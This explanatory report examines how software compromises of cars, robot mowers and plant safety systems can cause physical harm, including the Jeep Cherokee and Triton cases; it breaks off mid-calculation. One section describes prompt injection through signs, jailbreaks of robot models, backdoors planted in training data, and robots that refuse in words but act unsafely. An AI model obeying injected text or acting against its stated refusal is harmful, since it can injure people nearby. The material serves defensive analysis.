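# Cyber-physical attack surfaces of AI-enabled machines and their safety consequences

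## How a software compromise becomes a physical injury

A cyber-physical system uses software to read sensors and command parts that act on the physical world. Examples include cars, drones, robot lawnmowers, humanoid robots and chemical plants. Automatic control long predates the computer (the steam governor dates from 1788), but Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term "cyber-physical system" only in 2006, according to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021). At the time, engineers were moving the controls of power grids, waterworks and factories from isolated lines onto networked computers.

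An attacker who breaks into one of these machines may be able to start a blade or keep a brake from engaging, as well as steal or destroy data as they could on an office computer. The steps from the break-in to control of the blade or brake are much the same in a mower as in a car, but they are easier to follow in the mower.

### The control loop of a robot mower

Yarbo's product page, *Lawn Mower Module*, describes a machine of about 90 kg that drives on tracks and cuts with two five-blade discs. It detects obstacles with a stereo camera, an ultrasonic sensor and a bumper. It locates itself by satellite, with help from the camera and motion sensors. The owner controls it from a phone app, and the machine has 4G, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

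While it mows, a machine like this repeats one cycle. Its sensors produce readings, such as an image, an echo or a position. Software combines these to estimate where the mower is, where the lawn ends and whether anything stands in the way. The software then uses that estimate and the owner's instruction, such as to mow the back lawn in parallel lines, to decide where to go next. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes the output of this planning stage as waypoints or a path, which a control stage converts into commands, such as a speed for each track. Each command goes to an actuator, a part such as a motor, brake or valve that turns commands into physical action. The mower moves, and the sensors take their next readings from a new place.

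One line of notation holds the whole cycle:

u = π_θ(o, g)

In the formula, o is what the machine senses, g is its instruction and u is the command sent to the actuators. π is the rule that produces u from o and g, and θ is whatever determines that rule: program code, settings and, in a machine that has learned from data, its learned parameters. The controller is the hardware and software that apply the rule. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots that run on large AI models, splits the rule into separate modules for perception, planning, action choice and motion control. This division helps trace faults, but the short formula is enough to show where an outsider can interfere.

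The formula describes a single pass, but the passes are not independent, because each command changes what the machine senses next. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in a robot with a disturbed camera image. The image alters the robot's action, which moves the camera to a worse viewpoint for the next image. A small error can therefore grow over many cycles.

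### Where an outsider can act

An attacker can sometimes falsify o without breaking into the software, by spoofing a sensor, or feeding it a false signal that it registers as real. Cardenas cites work in which loudspeakers disturbed a drone's gyroscope. Old readings can do as much damage as false ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robots, warns that delayed or replayed sensor data may look valid unless the system has trusted timestamps and can authenticate the source. If a mower receives a ten-second-old picture of an empty lawn, nothing in the picture will make it stop for a child who has since walked onto the grass.

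The instruction g is a simpler target. An attacker who gets into the owner's account or impersonates the app can send the mower somewhere else while every component works as designed. According to Cardenas, the intruders who caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 worked this way, sending malicious commands from compromised control-room computers.

Changing θ has the most lasting effect, since it alters every later command. Much of θ is in firmware, the software stored in a device to run its hardware. An intruder with root access, full administrative control of a computer, can usually replace that software or edit its settings, including speed limits. If the device does not check its firmware at start-up, the change may survive a restart, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues note in *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in machines that combine AI with physical action.

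The remaining target is u, the command sent from the controller to the motor. An attacker can insert, alter or block a command, and blocking a "stop" may be the worst of these. Feng and colleagues describe hardware spliced into the line between controller and motor that rewrites commands. Cardenas reports experiments in which electromagnetic interference alone made a servo, a type of position-controlled motor, follow an attacker's commands.

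Real attacks can combine false commands with false data. Stuxnet, a worm (malicious software that spreads from device to device without human action) discovered in 2010, made the motors of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran run at the wrong speeds until the centrifuges broke down. It also altered the data from the controller so the operators did not see what was happening.

All of this is hijacking, in which an outsider takes over what a machine does by replacing or steering its commands, inputs, instructions or software. A separate problem is that an AI system may do harm with no outsider involved, by pursuing an aim nobody intended.

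### The attack surface and its parts

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *attack surface* in its glossary as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For machines that can injure people, the most important points are those where an outsider can feed in data or commands.

Radio and network links are the most obvious entry points. In 2000 a contractor in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used commercially available radios and stolen control software to make his laptop appear to be a pumping station in the council's sewage network. Over three months he released more than 750,000 gallons of untreated sewage into parks, rivers and hotel grounds, according to Cardenas. The mower has three radio links, and two of them can carry traffic from far outside the garden.

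The links to these machines often depend on cloud accounts. If a phone app connects to a machine through the manufacturer's servers, an attacker who controls those servers, or has a password that many machines share, may be able to reach the whole fleet (all machines of a make that depend on the same software, credentials or cloud service). This seems to be the biggest difference in scale between a software attack and ordinary sabotage, which requires a visit to each machine.

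The legitimate purpose of an update channel is to change θ. FJDynamics, another mower maker, lists over-the-air updates among its product's features, as many manufacturers do. These updates let a manufacturer fix a known flaw quickly, but they give the same reach to anyone who can forge one. An attacker can also gain this reach through a supplier, though more slowly. Feng and colleagues describe malicious logic that a supplier, or someone inside one, could build into a chip or a vendor's software package, where it would stay dormant until a particular trigger activated it.

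An attacker needs physical access to the machine to use its maintenance ports. Circuit boards commonly carry connectors that engineers use to diagnose faults and load firmware. If the manufacturer leaves them open, a person with the right probe may be able to halt the processor, read its memory or change the limits on an actuator. The rest of the attack surface consists of the sensors and, in newer machines, the language and vision models that interpret sensor data.

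A compromise at one of these points can injure someone only if its effect reaches an actuator. Feng and colleagues trace three paths by which this happens. A laser pulse aimed at a range sensor creates a phantom obstacle, and the vehicle brakes hard. An unauthorised program joins the robot's internal message network and publishes a false speed setting, which pushes a motor beyond its safe range. Poisoned training data leaves a hidden behaviour in a model, which a particular scene triggers long afterwards. Each path crosses several components, any of which could in principle reject the bad value, but whether one does depends largely on which failures its designers expected.

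### Safety is not security

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against adversaries. Accidents and attacks can have identical outcomes. For example, Feng and colleagues note that an attacker's pulse or a chance reflection can mislead a laser range sensor in the same way. But the causes differ, and so do the methods for dealing with them.

SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition of an amendment to the European mower standard, requires robot mowers to have a manual stop on top that overrides all other controls. The blades must stop within two seconds when a sensor detects that someone has lifted or tilted the mower. In automatic mode, the mower must not go more than its own length beyond the edge of its working area. Each of these is a safety function, a part of a machine whose only purpose is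 to prevent or limit injury.

The test method is designed for accidental faults. Where the manual stop or the boundary limit depends on an electronic circuit, testers apply a list of faults to that circuit one at a time. This is reasonable for accidents because independent faults seldom coincide. An intruder, however, can cause several faults at once and choose when they happen, for example by moving the boundary, suppressing the obstacle sensor, and then starting the blades.

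According to Cardenas, conventional protections are designed for "independent, non-malicious failures", and an adversary gets past them by causing failures of a different kind. For example, power-grid operators use software that discards implausible measurements, but researchers showed that an attacker can still mislead the operators badly with false measurements that fit a plausible state of the grid. Operators also design the grid to survive the loss of any single component, but this works only if the protective equipment reacts as they configured it, and an intruder can change the configuration.

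So a machine can hold a valid safety certificate and have little security. A safety function is more likely to survive a break-in if it doesn't run through software the intruder controls. A stop button that physically cuts the motor's power should still work, whereas one that sends a stop signal to the main program may not. The mower standard permits a manual stop that relies on a programmable circuit, provided the software can handle a specified set of faults. Feng and colleagues go further, calling for stopping functions that work even when an attacker has compromised the main controller.

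Security measures can also interfere with safety. Cardenas mentions a power plant that shut down because a computer restarted after a patch and medical devices whose access controls could keep paramedics out in an emergency.

### What decides how bad the injury is

Whether a software compromise injures someone depends mostly on how much energy the machine can release, how close it is to people, how quickly the danger develops, and whether anyone or anything can stop it in time.

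A body of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². Gear Culture's *Yarbo M Series* gives the top speed of a related Yarbo model with its mower attached as 3.3 feet per second, or 1 m/s. At that speed, a 90 kg mower has ½ × 90 × 1² = 45 joules of kinetic energy. An 1,800 kg car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) has ½ × 1,800 × 30² = 810,000 joules, which is 18,000 times as much. The car's mass accounts for a factor of 20 and its speed for a factor of 900, because kinetic energy increases with the square of speed.

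Forty-five joules is still more than the 5 joules that the mower standard allows a machine in automatic mode to impart to an obstruction. If all its kinetic energy went into the obstruction, a 90 kg mower would have to slow to about 0.33 m/s before contact to meet that limit. Where sensors and software control the slowing, an attacker may be able to prevent it. The 45 joules probably understate the danger to a foot or hand because they leave out the blades. A spinning disc stores additional energy, and a sharp edge can cause a serious wound with little energy.

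A car's stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is its initial speed, t is the delay before it begins to brake and a is its constant deceleration. At 30 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car travels 15 m before the brakes act and about 56 m afterwards, or 71 m in all. It would hit a person standing 50 m ahead at roughly 18 m/s, even though the driver and brakes had both performed well. An attacker who delays the brake command by another half second adds 15 m to the stopping distance, and one who halves the braking force adds about 56 m.

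At 1 m/s, the mower moves at a slow walking pace, so most adults could step out of its way, but a sleeping person or a small child might not be able to. An industrial plant may store far more energy than a moving car, but a dangerous pressure can take minutes or longer to build up. This gives the operators time to act, although the extra time helps little if the attacker also controls what the instruments display.

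### What language and vision models add

None of the above requires artificial intelligence. Gong and colleagues observe that robots running on large AI models inherit the older weaknesses, including vulnerability to false sensor signals and insecure communication. These robots also acquire new ones. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, argues that every added capability, from perception through planning to the use of software tools, widens the attack surface, and that a compromise in perception can affect everything that depends on it.

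The most important addition concerns the boundary between o and g. A conventional robot accepts goals in a fixed format. A robot with a language model may also take in free speech, signs in its surroundings, web pages, stored memories and messages from other robots. Liu and colleagues write that once such content enters the loop, it can "acquire physical authority". A mower should treat a sign in the garden as part of the scene, but its model may treat the words on the sign as an order. This is prompt injection, the placing of text or speech where a language model will take it for an instruction. A better camera would not help, because the robot can already read the sign correctly. It needs some way to tell which sources are allowed to give it commands.

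Attackers can also target the model directly with a jailbreak, an input that makes a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *Physical AI* reports that RoboPAIR, an automated method for finding jailbreaks for robots, often reached success rates of 100% on three sets of harmful actions. Liu and colleagues are wary of such figures because physical harm requires the model to accept the request, the planner to turn it into a workable plan, and the robot to be able to carry it out. Many attacks that succeed as text fail at the later steps. Gong and colleagues also describe robots that refuse in words but perform the unsafe action anyway, so a robot's verbal response is a poor measure of what it will do.

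An attacker can alter the model parameters θ during training, before the machine reaches its owner. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) surveys models that convert images and instructions directly into movement. Developers typically adapt these models with recorded demonstrations, some from unvetted sources. Someone who tampers with the recordings may be able to plant a model backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Good performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because attackers design backdoors to preserve that performance.

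It is hard to say how much of this threatens machines now in use. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve sensors and perception, and 29, including some of the same studies, involve the interface between model and action. Only two deal with memory and other stored context. Liu and colleagues caution that these counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, not how often attacks occur. *Physical AI* also cites an evaluation, in simulation and on real robots, in which most attacks on models of this type made the robot fail aimlessly or freeze rather than move as the attacker wanted. A freeze that would be a nuisance in a lawn mower can kill if it happens to a car on a motorway.

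## The Jeep Cherokee, 2015: from a cellular link to the brakes

In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller of Twitter and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive, took over parts of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its mobile data connection. They had not altered the car beforehand, and the driver did not have to do anything. At low speed they could stop the engine, disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles as a result. The attack is still one of the best-documented cases of an intruder moving from a convenience feature, here the radio and navigation unit, to the parts that control a car's motion.

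### Why carmakers had dismissed earlier attacks

In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego sent their own messages over a car's internal network. They stopped its engine, interfered with its brakes and changed its speedometer display. Critics replied that the attack required close physical access and that anyone that close could cut a cable instead, according to Valasek and Miller (2015) in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*.

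The objection was fair as long as nobody could get into a car's systems from outside. In 2011 the same university groups did so through a car's music-file software, its Bluetooth connection and its telematics unit, which links it to the mobile network. They did not name the car or explain the attacks in detail, which probably made the result easier to ignore.

Valasek and Miller also began with a cable, connecting a laptop to the data ports of a 2010 Toyota Prius and a 2010 Ford Escape. They made the cars brake suddenly at high speed and steer towards oncoming traffic. Toyota responded that the industry focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle, and that its own systems were robust. In Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Miller cited this response as the reason for the Jeep project: "we figured we'd have to show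 them you can do it remotely".

They chose the Jeep after comparing the designs of many cars. It was one of three that seemed to combine a large attack surface, a simple internal network and many features that let software move the car, and it fitted their budget. They did not claim that other makes were safer, but they had picked a car that looked like a relatively easy target, so the experiment is weak evidence of how hard the average car of 2015 would have been to attack.

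### From the mobile network to the car's internal network

The attack entered the Jeep through Uconnect, an entertainment unit made by Harman that handled the radio, navigation, apps, Wi-Fi hotspot and mobile connection. Programs inside the unit sent requests to one another through a messaging service. Such a service normally needs to accept requests only from programs on the same computer, but the Jeep's also accepted them from the network without a password. One of the service's functions would run any command with root access.

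The researchers extended their range in stages. They first used the car's Wi-Fi, which reached about 32 metres and was available only if the owner paid for the hotspot. Then they found the same service open on the mobile connection. They assumed that the carrier, Sprint, would block traffic between its customers' devices, so they bought miniature base stations, made for homes with poor reception, and connected to the Jeep through one of those. The base station was unnecessary, because Sprint let any device on its network contact any other, anywhere in the country. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, reached the Jeep in St. Louis. CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015) pointed out that the attacker needed a device on Sprint's network, but an ordinary prepaid phone was enough.

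Control of the entertainment unit let the researchers track the car, set the fan speed, turn up the volume and disable the radio's knobs. They could not yet control the brakes, because the unit's main processor could not send messages on the vehicle's internal network. A second chip in the unit sent those messages, and the main processor could update that chip's firmware. The researchers wrote altered firmware that would transmit any message they chose, and installed it remotely.

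The division between the two chips would have been a much stronger barrier if the second chip had rejected firmware that did not come from the manufacturer. Because it did not, the researchers could use the update route to change the software on that one small chip and then insert commands meant for motors and brakes elsewhere in the car.

### The CAN bus

A modern car contains many small computers called electronic control units, each of which controls a part such as the brakes, the steering or a door. They communicate over a controller area network, or CAN bus, a set of wires that many units share. Bosch engineers developed it in the 1980s, when cars had no outside data connection.

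A CAN message has an identifier, which marks what the message is about (engine speed, for example), and up to eight bytes of data. It has no sender's address and no proof of origin. Every unit on the bus receives every message and acts on those with identifiers that its software is set to use. If the power-steering unit receives a well-formed command to apply a certain torque, nothing in the message shows whether it came from the parking computer or from the radio.

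Some of the Jeep's messages carried a counter and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. A checksum can catch corruption from electrical noise, but it doesn't keep out a forger, who can do the same calculation. Valasek and Miller recovered the formula from the parking computer's firmware and found that all the messages they cared about used it. To stop a forger, the sender would have to calculate the number with a secret key that the intruder doesn't have.

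The Jeep had two of these networks. One served mostly comfort functions such as heated seats and air conditioning. The other linked the engine, transmission, brakes, steering and airbag controller. The entertainment unit was connected to both, so anyone who could send messages from it could reach either network.

### How parking assistance gave software the power to steer

Messages on the bus can steer a car only if something other than the driver's hands can turn the wheels. Automated parking makes this possible because it needs a motor that can turn the steering and a steering unit that takes torque commands from another computer.

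The Jeep had several features of this kind. Adaptive cruise control could brake it to a complete stop behind another car. The collision-warning system could also brake, and was on unless the driver switched it off. A lane-departure system adjusted the steering if the car drifted. Valasek and Miller believed that these features made driving safer, and nothing in their experiment suggests otherwise. But an intruder on the internal network can try to use the same controls as the features. Valasek and Miller could already steer the Ford and the Toyota by message because automatic parking and lane keeping had been introduced since the 2010 experiments.

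### Which effects worked, and at what speed

The internal network carries ordinary messages, which circulate whenever the car is running, and diagnostic messages, which normally come from a mechanic's equipment. Diagnostic messages can trigger more drastic actions, such as shutting off a fuel injector or opening the brake system to bleed it, but most control units ignore them once the car exceeds about 5 to 10 mph.

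That rule explains most of the limits on the attack. The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a 2016 notice issued jointly with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists three effects that worked at 5 to 10 mph: shutting down the engine, steering the car and disabling the brakes. At any speed, the researchers could operate the door locks, turn signals, tachometer, radio, heating and GPS.

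The steering command itself was an ordinary message. In the Prius, the researchers could trigger the brakes by sending false collision-prevention messages more often than the real unit sent true ones, because the brake controller followed whichever it received more frequently. The Jeep was better designed, since its brake controller switched off collision prevention when it received contradictory messages, and parking assistance shut down in the same way. The researchers got around this by using a diagnostic message to stop the real parking computer from sending messages, which left only their own steering commands. But the diagnostic message worked only at low speed, so the steering attack did too. At the time of the first press reports, they could steer only in reverse, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled*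 (2015).

A car can still be dangerous at low speed. At 10 mph (4.5 m/s), an 1,800 kg car has about 18,000 joules of kinetic energy, 400 times as much as a 90 kg robot mower at its top speed. People drive at this speed through car parks and past schools.

The FBI's list also leaves out the transmission. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) reports that the researchers disabled it while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, was driving the Jeep in traffic. He had to stop and restart the car to get it working again. Losing drive in fast traffic is dangerous even when the brakes and steering still work, because the cars behind may not slow down in time. According to Scientific American, the researchers later cut the brakes and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. The car was presumably moving slowly by then, since the brake attack worked only at low speed.

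In 2016 the two researchers showed that they could now apply the parking brake, interfere with cruise control and turn the wheel sharply while the car was moving. They did this with a laptop plugged into the diagnostic port of a Jeep that lacked the 2015 fix, after replacing some of its firmware to disable safety checks. Fiat Chrysler replied that the researchers had found no new remote route and that the attack was highly unlikely to work on up-to-date software. Engadget's security expert called it "sort of a non-threat".

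That seems right as a judgement of the danger to Jeep owners in 2016. The result still matters for anyone who relies on the low-speed limit, because the limit was a rule in software that the researchers could remove by changing the software. The need for a cable is also less reassuring than it sounds, because some insurers and other companies supply wireless devices that drivers leave plugged into the same port. The FBI notice warned that an attacker might reach a car through one of these.

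### The carrier's block and the recall

To find out how many cars were exposed, the researchers scanned Sprint's network for vehicles with the open service, without breaking into them. They recorded 2,695 vehicles and came across 21 of them twice. They then borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. If a first sample contains M animals, a second contains C, and R appear in both, one estimate of the population is

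N ≈ (M − 1)(C − 1) / (R − 2)

Few repeats imply a large population. With M and C both set to 2,695 and R to 21, the estimate is about 382,000 vehicles, plus or minus 89,000. Valasek and Miller acknowledged that their scan did not quite fit the method's assumptions, and the recall covered nearly four times as many vehicles as they had estimated. One likely reason is that a parked car with its electronics off does not respond to a scan.

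They also noted that the flaw would have allowed a worm to spread from car to car, though they did not write one.

Fiat Chrysler had months of warning before the attack became public. The researchers reported the exposed service in October 2014, the reprogramming of the second chip in March 2015 and access over the mobile network in May. The company released a patch on 16 July, five days before *Wired* published its article. Sprint then blocked the traffic used in the attack, on 23 July according to Fiat Chrysler and 24 July according to the researchers. Fiat Chrysler announced a recall on 24 July. It had at first planned to offer updates to the owners of 471,000 vehicles, but expanded this to 1.4 million at the urging of regulators.

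NHTSA treated the flaw as an unreasonable safety risk because an intruder could manipulate critical controls, a huge number of vehicles might be affected, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work, which made an attack likely. Without the threat of publication, though, the flaw might have gone unfixed for longer.

Sprint's block protected every car at once, including those whose owners ignored the recall, but it did not stop an attacker within Wi-Fi range. The software update was meant to close the short-range routes. US-CERT stressed in *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* that the software in each car remained vulnerable until someone patched it, though it also judged a working attack difficult to build. Fiat Chrysler mailed owners the update on a USB drive, and the FBI pointed out in its notice that a criminal could mail out drives of their own.

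At about this time, NHTSA also imposed a $105 million penalty on Fiat Chrysler for its handling of 23 earlier recalls. Some coverage wrongly linked the penalty to the Jeep hack.

There is no good evidence that anyone used the flaw to harm a driver. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no unauthorised remote hack of any of its vehicles. NHTSA's investigators collected 30 reports of thefts or odd behaviour that owners blamed on hacking, but 26 of these came after the press coverage, which suggests that the publicity prompted many of them.

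The CERT Coordination Center said software updates were necessary but not enough. It advised carmakers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and remote communications, or at least to limit access between them.

### Remote attacks on cars in 2025 and 2026

Carmakers commonly separate a car's internal networks with a gateway, which passes only permitted messages between them. The gateway is itself a computer that attackers can target. *Over-the-Air*, a conference paper about remote attacks on Tesla's Model S and Model X in 2016 and 2017, describes taking over the gateway by bypassing the check that should have rejected unauthorised software.

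The best-documented recent attack was on a 2020 Nissan Leaf, which also had a gateway. Researchers at PCAutomotive, a vehicle security testing company, presented it in 2025. *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*, by Evdokimov and Motspan, describes a path much like the one through the Jeep. The researchers entered the entertainment unit by Bluetooth, which required them to be nearby while a particular menu was open on the car's screen. They then set up lasting access over the internet and exploited a flaw in a second chip that handled CAN traffic. The gateway filtered messages from the entertainment unit but let through the range used for diagnostic commands.

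This gave them control of the door locks, mirrors, horn, wipers, lights and steering wheel. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that they could control these functions while the car was moving, but doesn't give a speed. Evdokimov and Motspan do not list the brakes or the accelerator among their commands. The attack therefore reached the steering, but it was narrower than the Jeep attack and needed an initial visit.

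Nissan confirmed the flaws in January 2024, five months after the first report. In September 2024, Bosch, whose software ran in the entertainment unit, told the researchers that it had heard nothing from Nissan about the flaws. Such delays matter because a supplier may sell similar parts to other carmakers.

*Grand theft telematics* (2025), from the security company Kaspersky, describes an audit of an unnamed carmaker that began with a flaw in a contractor's public web application. The auditors used weak passwords and stored credentials to reach the servers that manage the carmaker's connected vehicles. From there they could send altered firmware to a car's telematics unit, and through it reach the CAN bus, the engine and the transmission. According to Kaspersky, an attacker could have forced gear changes or switched off the engine in a moving car, and the flaw exposed all of the manufacturer's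 connected vehicles. If so, this goes beyond the Jeep attack in both reach and effect. But the public evidence is thinner, because the source is a press release that describes what an attacker could do rather than a test on the road.

Smart buses have had the same basic problem as the Jeep. OODA Loop's *Free Wi-Fi Leaves Buses Vulnerable to Remote Hacking* reports that two researchers found one router serving both the passengers' Wi-Fi and the buses' onboard systems. Because nothing separated the two, the researchers reached the driver-assistance functions, though this access doesn't show that they could steer or brake a bus.

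The widest attack of 2026 went through carmakers' servers rather than the cars' own computers. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, recounts how he and another researcher, Sam Curry, examined the servers behind a major carmaker's phone app. He first worked out which servers the app contacts when an owner unlocks a car remotely. Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, traces the break-in to a default administrator password on the login servers. The researchers unlocked and started test cars. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers* (2026) reports that the flaws affected two carmakers across several world regions and have since been fixed.

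These reports describe control of locks and ignition, not steering or brakes. Part of the reason may be that an intruder on a server like this sends the car the same instructions as an owner's app, which has no control for the brakes. The audited carmaker's servers were more dangerous because they could also replace firmware, which could give an intruder access to everything the new firmware could reach. Remote starting can still cause harm, because an engine running in a closed garage can fill it with carbon monoxide.

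Researchers at the University of Gothenburg think that security flaws have shifted from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services around it (Göteborgs universitet, *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*, 2026). McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, attributes more than a third of connected-car flaws to these outside sources. That is a large share, but most of the flaws could still be in the cars themselves.

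Equipment that carmakers did not install can have the same weakness. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (2026) describes an alarm that dealers, mainly in Southern California, have fitted to at least 2.2 million cars since 2017. All the devices used the same secret key, so the researchers who recovered it could unlock any of the cars by Bluetooth from up to five yards away. They could also stop a parked car from starting, but could not shut off a running engine. The alarm's maker, Acrisure, released a fix in July 2026. Owners have to install it themselves through an app, but many do not know they have the device, which stays active even if the buyer declined the alarm.

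## Triton, 2017: an attack on a plant's safety system

Unlike the Jeep, refineries and chemical plants normally have a second set of controllers, separate from those that run the process, whose only function is to stop it when it becomes dangerous. In 2017 intruders installed malicious software on these safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down twice, but there was no explosion. Investigators have called the software Triton, Trisis and HatMan. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the attack as the first designed to allow deaths and environmental damage if a plant entered an unsafe state.

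### What a safety instrumented system does

Suppose a vessel normally runs at a pressure of 10 bar and can withstand 20. The plant's ordinary control system reads the pressure and keeps adjusting a valve to hold it near 10. A safety instrumented system reads the pressure through its own sensor and does not intervene until the reading reaches, say, 15 bar. It then closes the feed valve and shuts the process down, which engineers call a trip. Cisco, the network equipment maker, similarly describes the system as checking whether a process is within set limits and, if it is not, triggering alarms and putting the plant in a safe state.

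The plant has two loops. In the notation used for the mower, the control system turns sensor readings o and a production goal g into a stream of commands u. The safety system has its own readings and its own rule, and nearly all its commands amount to "stop". Because it has no production goal, its rule never trades safety against output.

Manufacturers design safety controllers to fail predictably. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, lists their usual features: several main processors, self-checks, and careful detection of faulty inputs and outputs. When such a controller finds a fault it cannot resolve, it typically shuts the process down, which costs money but leaves the plant in a known state.

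The Saudi plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which Cisco says are used at more than 15,000 sites. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, some of the plant's controllers protected sulfur recovery and burner management. Sulfur recovery handles hydrogen sulfide, a flammable gas that can kill at low concentrations. Burner management prevents unburnt fuel from collecting in a furnace. A malfunction in either could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas.

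### From the office network to the safety controllers

Most of what is publicly known about the intruders' route comes from prosecutors' allegations in a US indictment. According to Dark Reading's summary, the intruders entered the company's office network in May 2017, though the indictment does not describe how. They then moved to a historian server, which stores plant measurements and so has links to the control system. From there they used stolen credentials to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers, and installed a remote-access backdoor on it.

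The safety controllers were separate devices meant to back up the plant's main control system. But Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* notes that the attacker came in through that main system, which was "in some manner integrated" with the safety system. Plants have ordinary reasons to link the two, such as letting engineers see safety data alongside other measurements.

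The one remaining physical barrier was the controller's key switch. A Triconex controller accepts new programs only when someone has turned its key to "program". Some of the plant's controllers were already in that mode, and the intruders chose one of them. Leaving the key there is bad practice, though ICS-CERT concedes that many plants need program mode regularly because they often change their processes. Turning the key back after an infection would not have disabled the malware, which accepted commands whatever the key's position.

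### What the malware could change

Triton altered the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory. This change let an intruder read and change the memory and run new code on demand, which the FBI describes as complete remote control of the safety system. In the example above, an intruder with that control could raise the trip point from 15 bar to 25, or stop the controller from closing the valve. Prosecutors allege that the intruders wanted the plant to run unsafely while it appeared normal, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The malware could not change the permanent copy of the firmware, so a restart would presumably have removed it, but a safety controller may run for a long time without restarting.

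The controllers accepted programming commands without authentication, much as the units on the Jeep's internal network accepted messages from any sender. Later Triconex models checked for a digital signature. ICS-CERT thought this would be a temporary fix at best, because an intruder who controlled the engineering workstation could use the signing credentials stored there.

The FBI reports that Schneider fixed a vulnerability in the affected model in June 2018, and that some plants were still using older versions in 2022. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the security company Dragos, now looks too generous in saying that the attack used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products.

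### Why the plant shut down

The intruders installed an early version of Triton in June 2017. Within minutes the safety system detected a fault and shut the refinery down. In August they installed a version tailored to the plant's controllers. It copied itself to several other controllers within hours, and the safety system tripped again.

According to the FBI, bugs in Triton caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The intruders might have remained in place if the malware had been better written, or if the controllers had been designed to keep running through an unexplained fault. ICS-CERT warned that the malware's makers could have fixed the bugs since, so a later version might not fail in the same way.

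The August shutdown led the owner to investigate, and the investigators found the malware. Evidently no one had removed the intruders after the June shutdown, since they were back at the safety controllers weeks later. Even after the August shutdown, they broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. The security company Dragos found the malware in mid-November, and another, FireEye, published its analysis in December.

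The US government holds a Russian state research institute, TsNIIKhM, responsible. In June 2021 a grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there, on charges of attempting to damage an energy facility, conspiring to do so, and conspiring to commit computer fraud. The Department of Justice made the indictment public in March 2022. Prosecutors also allege that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers. The indictment does not name the Saudi plant, but Hart Energy notes that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast.

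### What an explosion would have required

The known physical effects were two emergency shutdowns. Neither the FBI nor the Department of Justice describes an injury, a fire or a release of gas.

Triton could not have caused an explosion alone. ICS-CERT points out that safety systems do not directly control the process, so disabling one will not make a properly working process misbehave. Something else has to push the pressure or temperature out of range, which an attacker could do through the control system, for instance by keeping a feed pump running against a closed outlet. The intruders at the Saudi plant may have been close to having that access, because the workstation they used belonged to the control system. They would also have needed to know which combination of valves and pumps was dangerous, and how long it would take to do damage.

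Some protections also cannot be disabled through software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, whatever a computer commands. An attacker would have to find a hazard that such devices did not cover, or one that developed too fast for them. Operators might still notice the problem and stop the process by hand. Whether a release injured anyone would depend on the wind, the warning time and how many people were nearby.

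The attacker could instead disable the safety system and wait for an accident. The plant might run normally for months, until a pump failed or a valve stuck and the safety system did not shut the process down. The attacker would have little control over the date or the damage, but the accident might look like ordinary equipment failure.

Stuxnet kept operators at Natanz from noticing its attack by showing them normal readings. Triton targeted the automatic protection that is supposed to work even when operators notice nothing. An attacker who combined the two methods could disturb the process, hide the disturbance and block the automatic shutdown. ICS-CERT considered Triton the greater technical advance because it could take over a safety system. Stuxnet had far greater physical effects, since it destroyed equipment and Triton only stopped a plant.

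### Why two safe layers can fail together

Engineers justify a separate safety system partly with a calculation. Call each occasion on which a disturbance requires the plant's protections to act a demand. Suppose, for illustration, that the control layer fails on one demand in 100 and the safety layer on one in 1,000. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(control fails) × P(safety fails, given that control has failed)

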